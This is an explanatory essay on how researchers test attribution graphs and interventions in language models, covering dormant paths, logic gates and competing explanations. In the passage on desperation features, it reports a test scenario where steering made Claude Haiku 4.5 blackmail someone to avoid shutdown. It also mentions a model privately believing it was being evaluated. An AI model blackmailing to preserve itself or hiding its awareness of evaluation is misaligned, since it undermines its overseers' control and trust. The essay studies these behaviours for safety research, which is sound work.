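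The simplest test is to run the original model again with its recorded divisors. If the result now has the predicted size, normalization caused the difference. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that normalization explains much of their graphs' error in size over many layers. In GPT-2 XL, however, Gupta and colleagues found that final normalization made up for at most 0.21 logits of the damage from ablating heads, and slightly increased the damage once they had ablated more than about 140.

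### When failure counts against the graph

An intervention tests the graph together with several assumptions, such as that the supernode is complete and the dose is suitable. A failed prediction means that something is wrong, but it doesn't show whether the fault is in the graph or in one of the assumptions. The prediction may also not have come from the graph. In the addition experiment, for instance, the answer of 91 contradicted a pattern that the researchers had noticed, not the graph.

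Suppose an intervention fails 30% of the time when the graph is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. A failure then multiplies the odds that the graph is right by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. If the odds started at 4 to 1, one failure would reduce them to 1.5 to 1, so the graph would still be slightly more likely right than wrong. Three independent failures would reduce the same starting odds to about 1 to 5.

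Repeated failures with the same incomplete supernode aren't independent, because the same omission can cause all of them. Failures are stronger evidence against the graph when they persist across different supernodes, doses and patching methods, and across other prompts where the graph shows the same mechanism.

Each explanation for a failure can itself be tested. If backups are hiding an effect, freezing them should reveal it. If normalization changed the effect's size, restoring the old divisors should correct it. If these tests still don't reveal the effect, researchers should stop using those explanations to defend the graph. Otherwise, they could blame almost any failed prediction on self-repair or an unknown feature.

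The researcher should then reject only the part of the graph that failed. For example, the Aunt Sally graph is incomplete, but the model does copy "Sally" as the graph shows. In the three-feature example, the path through B is wrong if removing B leaves the logit unchanged. This assumes that attention is frozen and that there are no errors, backups or newly active features.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Result that supports this cause |
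|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Incomplete supernode | Add related features at the same mild dose | The effect grows as their edges predict |
| No effect | Error node | Remove the error vector as well | The effect appears, but not with a random vector |
| No effect | Self-repair | Freeze suspected backups at their original outputs | The effect appears |
| No effect | Wrong mechanism in the transcoder | Remove an intermediate step alone | The answer stays the same after the other causes are ruled out |
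| Unexpected effect | Changed attention | Repeat with attention patterns frozen | The effect disappears |
| Unexpected effect | Silent feature switched on | Remove the contributions of newly active features | The effect disappears |
| Wrong sign | Opposing paths of the wrong size | Test each path while holding the other fixed | Each path has the predicted sign |
| Wrong sign | Excessive self-repair | Freeze the components that compensate | The sign becomes correct |
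| Wrong size | Changed normalization | Repeat with the recorded divisors | The size becomes correct |
| Wrong size | Dose outside the natural range | Try several factors between 0 and 1 | The predicted slope appears at mild doses |

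## What a successful intervention proves

When a researcher suppresses the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and "Austin" becomes less likely, the result could support any of these claims, each stronger than the one before:

- Changing this direction can change the output.
- The features represent Texas.
- They affect the answer through the features for saying "Austin".
- The model uses that path when nobody interferes.
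- It answers similar questions about other cities the same way.

The experiment supports the weakest claim almost by itself, but each stronger claim needs an extra premise that the same experiment usually doesn't test. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) call such premises identification assumptions, a term from econometrics. They read ten interpretability papers, including Dunefsky and colleagues' paper on transcoders, and judged that five offered a good test score as causal support without stating the assumptions that would justify it, and that three more did so in part. They picked the ten papers by hand, so these figures don't show how common the problem is. They also found no section on identification assumptions in a further audit of 30 papers, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details,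 where no such section would appear.

### Control over the output

A researcher who claims only that a direction can change the output still assumes that not just any disturbance of that size would cause the same change. The researcher can test this assumption with controls that use random directions and unrelated features of matching size.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "control handle" for a direction that reliably changes the output. It warns that a handle may not be a variable the model computes with. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than the experiments supported.

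Some people only need a way to control the model's behavior. For example, someone who wants the model to answer in Spanish can use the Spanish features without knowing how the model normally chooses its language.

### Features that predict and features that control

Researchers usually label a feature based on the texts that activate it. When they use that label to describe the feature's role, they assume that what activates the feature also shows how it affects the output, which can be false.

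Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network that shows the problem. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values, and combines them into an output equal to x:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

| Hidden value | On ordinary inputs | Predicts the output? | Changes the output if altered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x | Yes | No |
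| h₂ | Always 0 | No | Yes |
| h₃ | x | Yes | Yes |

Only h₃ both represents the answer and controls it. A researcher who looked only at when h₁ is high would conclude that it represents the answer, even though nothing in the network reads it. Steering alone would show that h₂ controls the answer, even though the network never uses it.

Language models have similar gaps. Joshi and colleagues mention linear probes, simple classifiers that read a concept from a model's activations. A probe can be very accurate even when steering the model along the probe's direction doesn't reliably change behaviour.

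Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes a test scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognizes the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Several features related to desperation had similar activating texts, but adding one of them made the model resort to blackmail, while adding any of the others had no effect. The effective feature was the only one whose connections to later features suggested acting on desperation, not just discussing it.

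That experiment shows which feature can produce blackmail. It doesn't show that the same feature would be responsible if a model blackmailed someone without steering, because the unsteered model refused. Like h₂, the feature might have an effect that the model doesn't normally use.

The best way to test a label is to ask the model a question that it would answer differently if a rival label were correct. The question about the hex value of green was a test of this kind. Asking for the largest city would test the California features in the same way.

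### Whether the effect follows the path drawn

A graph may correctly show that the Texas feature affects the answer "Austin" but show the wrong path between them. To accept the path, a researcher has to assume that no other route carries the effect. The next feature along the path becomes less active almost automatically when its input does, but the answer may change for some other reason.

Two further runs can test this. In one, the researcher changes the source and holds the intermediate feature at its original value. In the other, the researcher leaves the source alone and sets the intermediate feature to the value it would take if the source changed. In the three-feature example, removing A while holding B lowers the output logit by 2, and removing B alone lowers it by 4. Removing A with everything free to respond lowers it by 6, so the direct path and the path through B account for the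 whole effect. If the two partial effects had added up to 3, the graph would probably be missing a path.

If holding the intermediate feature fixed doesn't change the effect of the intervention, the effect doesn't depend on the graph's path through that feature. If the separate effects of two paths don't add up to their combined effect, the graph may be wrong, or the model may combine the paths in some way other than addition.

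### Necessity, sufficiency and logic gates

A part of a model is necessary for an output if the output disappears without it. It is sufficient if it can produce the output without the other parts under study. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference using three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums them.

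With two inputs, each worth 1, the gates behave as follows:

| Gate | Both inputs present | One removed | Both removed | Loss from removing one | Gain from restoring one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns both describe a gate with one input present and one missing, but they compare it with different starting points. Removing one input from the intact gate tests whether that input is necessary. Restoring one input when both are missing tests whether it is sufficient. Each input to an AND gate is necessary but not sufficient by itself, while each input to an OR gate is sufficient by itself but not necessary.

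If both inputs to an OR circuit are on, removing one leaves the output at 1 because the other is enough. A researcher who tested each input separately might conclude that neither does anything. That would be wrong, because removing both reduces the output to 0. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small are a rough example, although they become more active only after the main heads are removed.

A correct attribution graph can also contain an OR gate. Let P and Q be two features that are each active at 1, and let the model compute

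F = ReLU(P + Q), G = ReLU(P + Q − 1), logit = F − G

| | F | G | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q active | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| P removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

P has a graph influence of 1/2 on the logit, so it would rank as important. But the signed edges show that removing P lowers F and G equally, which leaves the logit unchanged. A researcher who relied on influence would mistake the null result for a failure of the graph, even though the graph predicts it.

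Testing every combination of features to find all the OR gates is impractical, because thirty features have 435 pairs and more than a billion combinations. Chen and colleagues instead test each connection in two ways. In noising, they run the original prompt and replace an activation with one from an altered prompt. In denoising, they run the altered prompt and restore an activation from the original. A connection that only noising detects belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising detects belongs to an OR gate, and one that both detect belongs to an ADDER.

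A test of this classification on GPT-2 Small used the sentences about Mary and John. Removing one connection to an AND gate changed the output about as much as removing two, while for ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect. Removing one connection to an OR gate did little, but this partly follows from the definition, because a connection counts as OR only if noising failed to detect it.

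In a less circular result, the inputs to an OR gate almost always came from components with the same function, while AND gates usually combined different functions. This is a good reason to suppress a whole supernode of features that play the same role, and not to conclude much when ablating only one of them doesn't change the output.

Suppressing Texas tests necessity, and adding California to the Dallas prompt comes closer to testing sufficiency. But California is sufficient only with the rest of the prompt in place, including the words that ask for a capital. Necessity also depends on what the researcher holds fixed, as Joshi and colleagues point out. A researcher can at least run the same prompt with and without the change, an exact comparison that medicine doesn't allow because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient.

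### A path the model doesn't normally use

An intervention may produce its effect through a path that is normally dormant. To claim that the model uses the path on the unaltered prompt, a researcher has to assume that the intervention didn't activate it. Makelov and colleagues showed that this assumption can be false even when the output changes exactly as predicted.

In their tiny network, h₃ carries the input to the output. Take an ordinary run with an input of 1 and a donor run with an input of 5:

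- Ordinary run: h = (1, 0, 1), and the output is 1.
- Donor run: h = (5, 0, 5), and the output is 5.

Now patch along the direction (1, 1, 0). This means measuring how far each run's hidden values extend along that direction, then giving the ordinary run the donor's amount. The two runs differ along it by (2, 2, 0), so the patched values are

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

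The network now behaves exactly as if its input had been 5, although h₃ is still 1. The patch worked by combining h₁, which differs between the runs but which nothing downstream uses, with h₂, which affects the output but is zero on every ordinary input. The two have no connection in an ordinary run. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that the direction (1, 1, 0) carries the input through the network.

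Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 Small. When the model completes a sentence about Mary and John, certain attention heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers trained one direction in the neurons of a nearby MLP layer and another in the residual stream, each to carry this signal. Earlier work had found that the MLP layer contributed little.

As a test, they removed the part of each direction that later weights map to zero. This part can be large in the MLP because its 3,072 neurons write to only 768 dimensions. The table shows how much of the right name's lead each patch removed. A figure above 100% means the wrong name came out ahead on average.

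| What they patched | Lead removed | After dropping the ignored part |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% |
| All the MLP's neurons | −8% | Not applicable |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that can't affect the output by itself. It is also strange for patching one direction to have such a large effect when patching the entire layer slightly favored the correct name. Two real signals that cancel within the layer could explain this, but Makelov and colleagues think that unlikely because, by their account, nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

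### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a good direction can include an ignored part. In their view, Makelov and colleagues discovered something about how networks distribute information, and interpretability methods should find it.

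Their main example is h₃, which is plainly the right direction in the tiny network. Removing the part of it that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. The patch loses 80% of the effect, so the test would reject the right answer.

That figure depends on whether the direction is rescaled after its ignored part is dropped, which shortens it from a length of 1 to about 0.45. Wu and colleagues say that the original code scales it back to 1, and they expect this to make the loss larger. In this network, rescaling removes the loss. Patching along the rescaled direction gives (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0) becomes the same vector after the same two steps, so it keeps its full effect too. With or without rescaling, the test can't separate the right direction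 from the misleading one in a network whose output depends on only one direction. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden values would swap the two directions. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where it clearly separated the MLP direction from the one in the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP patch flipped only 4.2% of GPT-2's predictions, which they count as a failure to find any structure. Measured by the share of the lead removed, a shift from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as removing about half the lead, even though no answer changes. This criticism of the measure is fair, but it doesn't show that the effect is unreal. The right name normally leads by about 3.5 logits, and Makelov and colleagues note that three components with an effect this size would reverse the answer.

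The reply is a good objection to defining an illusion by this one test. But a changed output still doesn't show that the network normally uses the component that was patched. The network never uses h₂ on an ordinary input, whether or not we call the patch that activates it an illusion.

The same problem affects attempts to find where a model stores a fact. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that a fact could be edited by changing weights in layers where it didn't seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can work by activating a dormant path, so a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was stored.

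Steering a transcoder feature is less exposed to this problem. The researcher adds the decoder vector after the MLP's last weight matrix, so that matrix cannot cancel any part of it. The transcoder is also trained to match the MLP's output on ordinary text, so suppressing an active feature should mostly remove something the layer really wrote, provided that the reconstruction is good and the steering factor is between 0 and 1. This reasoning does not apply to inverting a feature or adding one that was silent. Mildly suppressing Texas is therefore better evidence that the model uses Texas on the Dallas prompt than a swap that produces "Sacramento", which is better evidence of what the later layers can do with a state.

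### Other prompts

An attribution graph covers one prompt. A researcher who applies its mechanism to other prompts must assume that the same features play the same roles there, and many don't. Even when they do, the layers and strengths chosen for the intervention may suit only the first prompt.

Wu and colleagues make this objection to another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to return the second fact's answer, and it would probably fail on any other pair. Joshi and colleagues mention edited facts that revert when someone rephrases the question.

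The remedy is to choose the features, layers and strengths on one set of prompts and apply them unchanged to new ones, including some where the mechanism isn't supposed to operate. How many prompts a researcher needs depends on the claim. If an intervention succeeds on three prompts out of three, its failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Thirty successes out of thirty lower that limit to about 10%. Both limits apply only to prompts like the ones in the sample.

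If an intervention fails on new prompts, the result on the first prompt still holds. The model may use Texas as an intermediate step when the prompt mentions Dallas, but retrieve the capital directly for a more famous city. Hanna and Ameisen's planning features have similar limits, since they mattered for "an" but hardly at all for "a".

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that common tests of circuits may never favour one explanation, although the argument so far assumes that tests eventually will. They trained a small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, and then searched for explanations in two ways.

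First, they searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates that match the neurons' activations. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

The second search started from an algorithm. Méloux and colleagues chose two of the many ways to build XOR from simpler gates. For each, they looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. They tested each match by copying activations from one input to another and checking that the output changed as it would in the algorithm. They found 159 matches with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm.

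Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training the network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which do many tasks with the same weights, but nobody has shown that it is enough to solve the problem.

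The larger total is less worrying because a circuit passed the first search if it gave the right answers by itself, a much weaker requirement than predicting what happens in the whole network after an intervention. The 159 matches did have to pass intervention tests. Méloux and colleagues count any difference in location as a conflict. Some of the matches could be true together, for instance if two neurons hold copies of the same value, but the two algorithms are harder to reconcile.

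Attribution graphs avoid part of this problem because the method calculates the edges rather than searching for a set that fits, so one transcoder and one prompt give one graph. But researchers still have to choose the transcoder, and different choices can lead to very different explanations, as the per-layer and cross-layer graphs of the MIT License show.

Whether it matters that more than one explanation fits depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the dispute over dormant paths was largely about aims. For someone who wants to predict and control behaviour, an explanation that allows this may be good enough, even if another would work equally well. But an explanation that leaves two algorithms possible isn't enough for someone who wants to know how the network actually reached its answer.

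### How tests exclude rivals

Interventions can still establish a lot, because even when many explanations pass one kind of test, few may pass several kinds. If we applied seven independent tests to all 45,543 explanations of the XOR network, and one wrong explanation in five passed each test, fewer than one wrong explanation would remain on average.

Real tests are never fully independent, and repeating one kind adds little, so a good case study combines tests that rule out different alternative explanations. A model that was merely damaged shouldn't give a new answer that the researcher named in advance. That test wouldn't rule out a direct association between California and "Sacramento", but changing the question would. Holding the intermediate features fixed wouldn't block an effect that bypasses them, and an effect that relies on a dormant path should be absent when the intervention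 is weak. Anyone who still doubts the graph after all these tests needs a single alternative that explains every result, and that alternative will usually have to resemble the graph quite closely.

Agreement between methods is useful evidence if the methods would go wrong in different ways. Makelov and colleagues found one direction in GPT-2's residual stream by training it to change the model's answer. They calculated another, without training, from the direction that would most shift attention between the two names. Patching the calculated direction removed 111.5% of the correct name's lead, compared with 140.7% for the trained one. If the trained direction had exploited a dormant path, there would have been no reason to expect it to agree with one derived from the known mechanism. Agreement between two transcoders with the same training objective is weaker evidence because they may share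 the same bias.

Methods that don't use a transcoder provide a more independent check. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The training doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions. When the descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but hadn't said so, the researchers checked this with other methods, including other interpretability techniques and variations of the prompt. Findings from an attribution graph should be checked with other methods too.

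Some rival explanations will fit the results of every test that anyone can run. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the evidence can't distinguish. Researchers can still claim whatever these explanations have in common. If the model represents Texas before it answers in every remaining explanation of the Dallas prompt, that claim is well supported, even if the explanations differ on which features represent Texas.

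Lin and Liu's proposal would make such claims easier to judge. They want each paper to say whether its claim is causal, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. For a published swap, this could take one paragraph. The claim is that the model uses the state on this prompt, and the assumption is that the added features didn't create a new route. If they did, the swap supports only the claim about control.

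### The standard of explanation that researchers now seek

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have become less interested in complete explanations. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress empirically. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now prioritizes work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and descriptions of what models do at several levels of abstraction.

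This lowers the standard for only some uses. A monitor that flags deception needs a signal that predicts it, so h₁ would suffice as long as it keeps predicting deception. Steering a model away from deception requires control over that behavior. Lindsey also wants to find out why a model misbehaved in a particular incident, including what it was "thinking" and which parts of the context drove its decision. That requires showing that the model used a certain path in that run, without intervention. Dormant paths and multiple explanations are the biggest obstacles to showing this.

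If a graph traces the decision in such an incident to a particular sentence in the prompt, investigators can delete or reword the sentence and run the model again. This avoids off-distribution activations almost entirely, because the model computes every activation itself from text it could plausibly have received. The rerun can't confirm the internal steps, but if the decision doesn't change, either the graph was wrong about the sentence or something else in the prompt was enough to produce the same decision, as in an OR gate.
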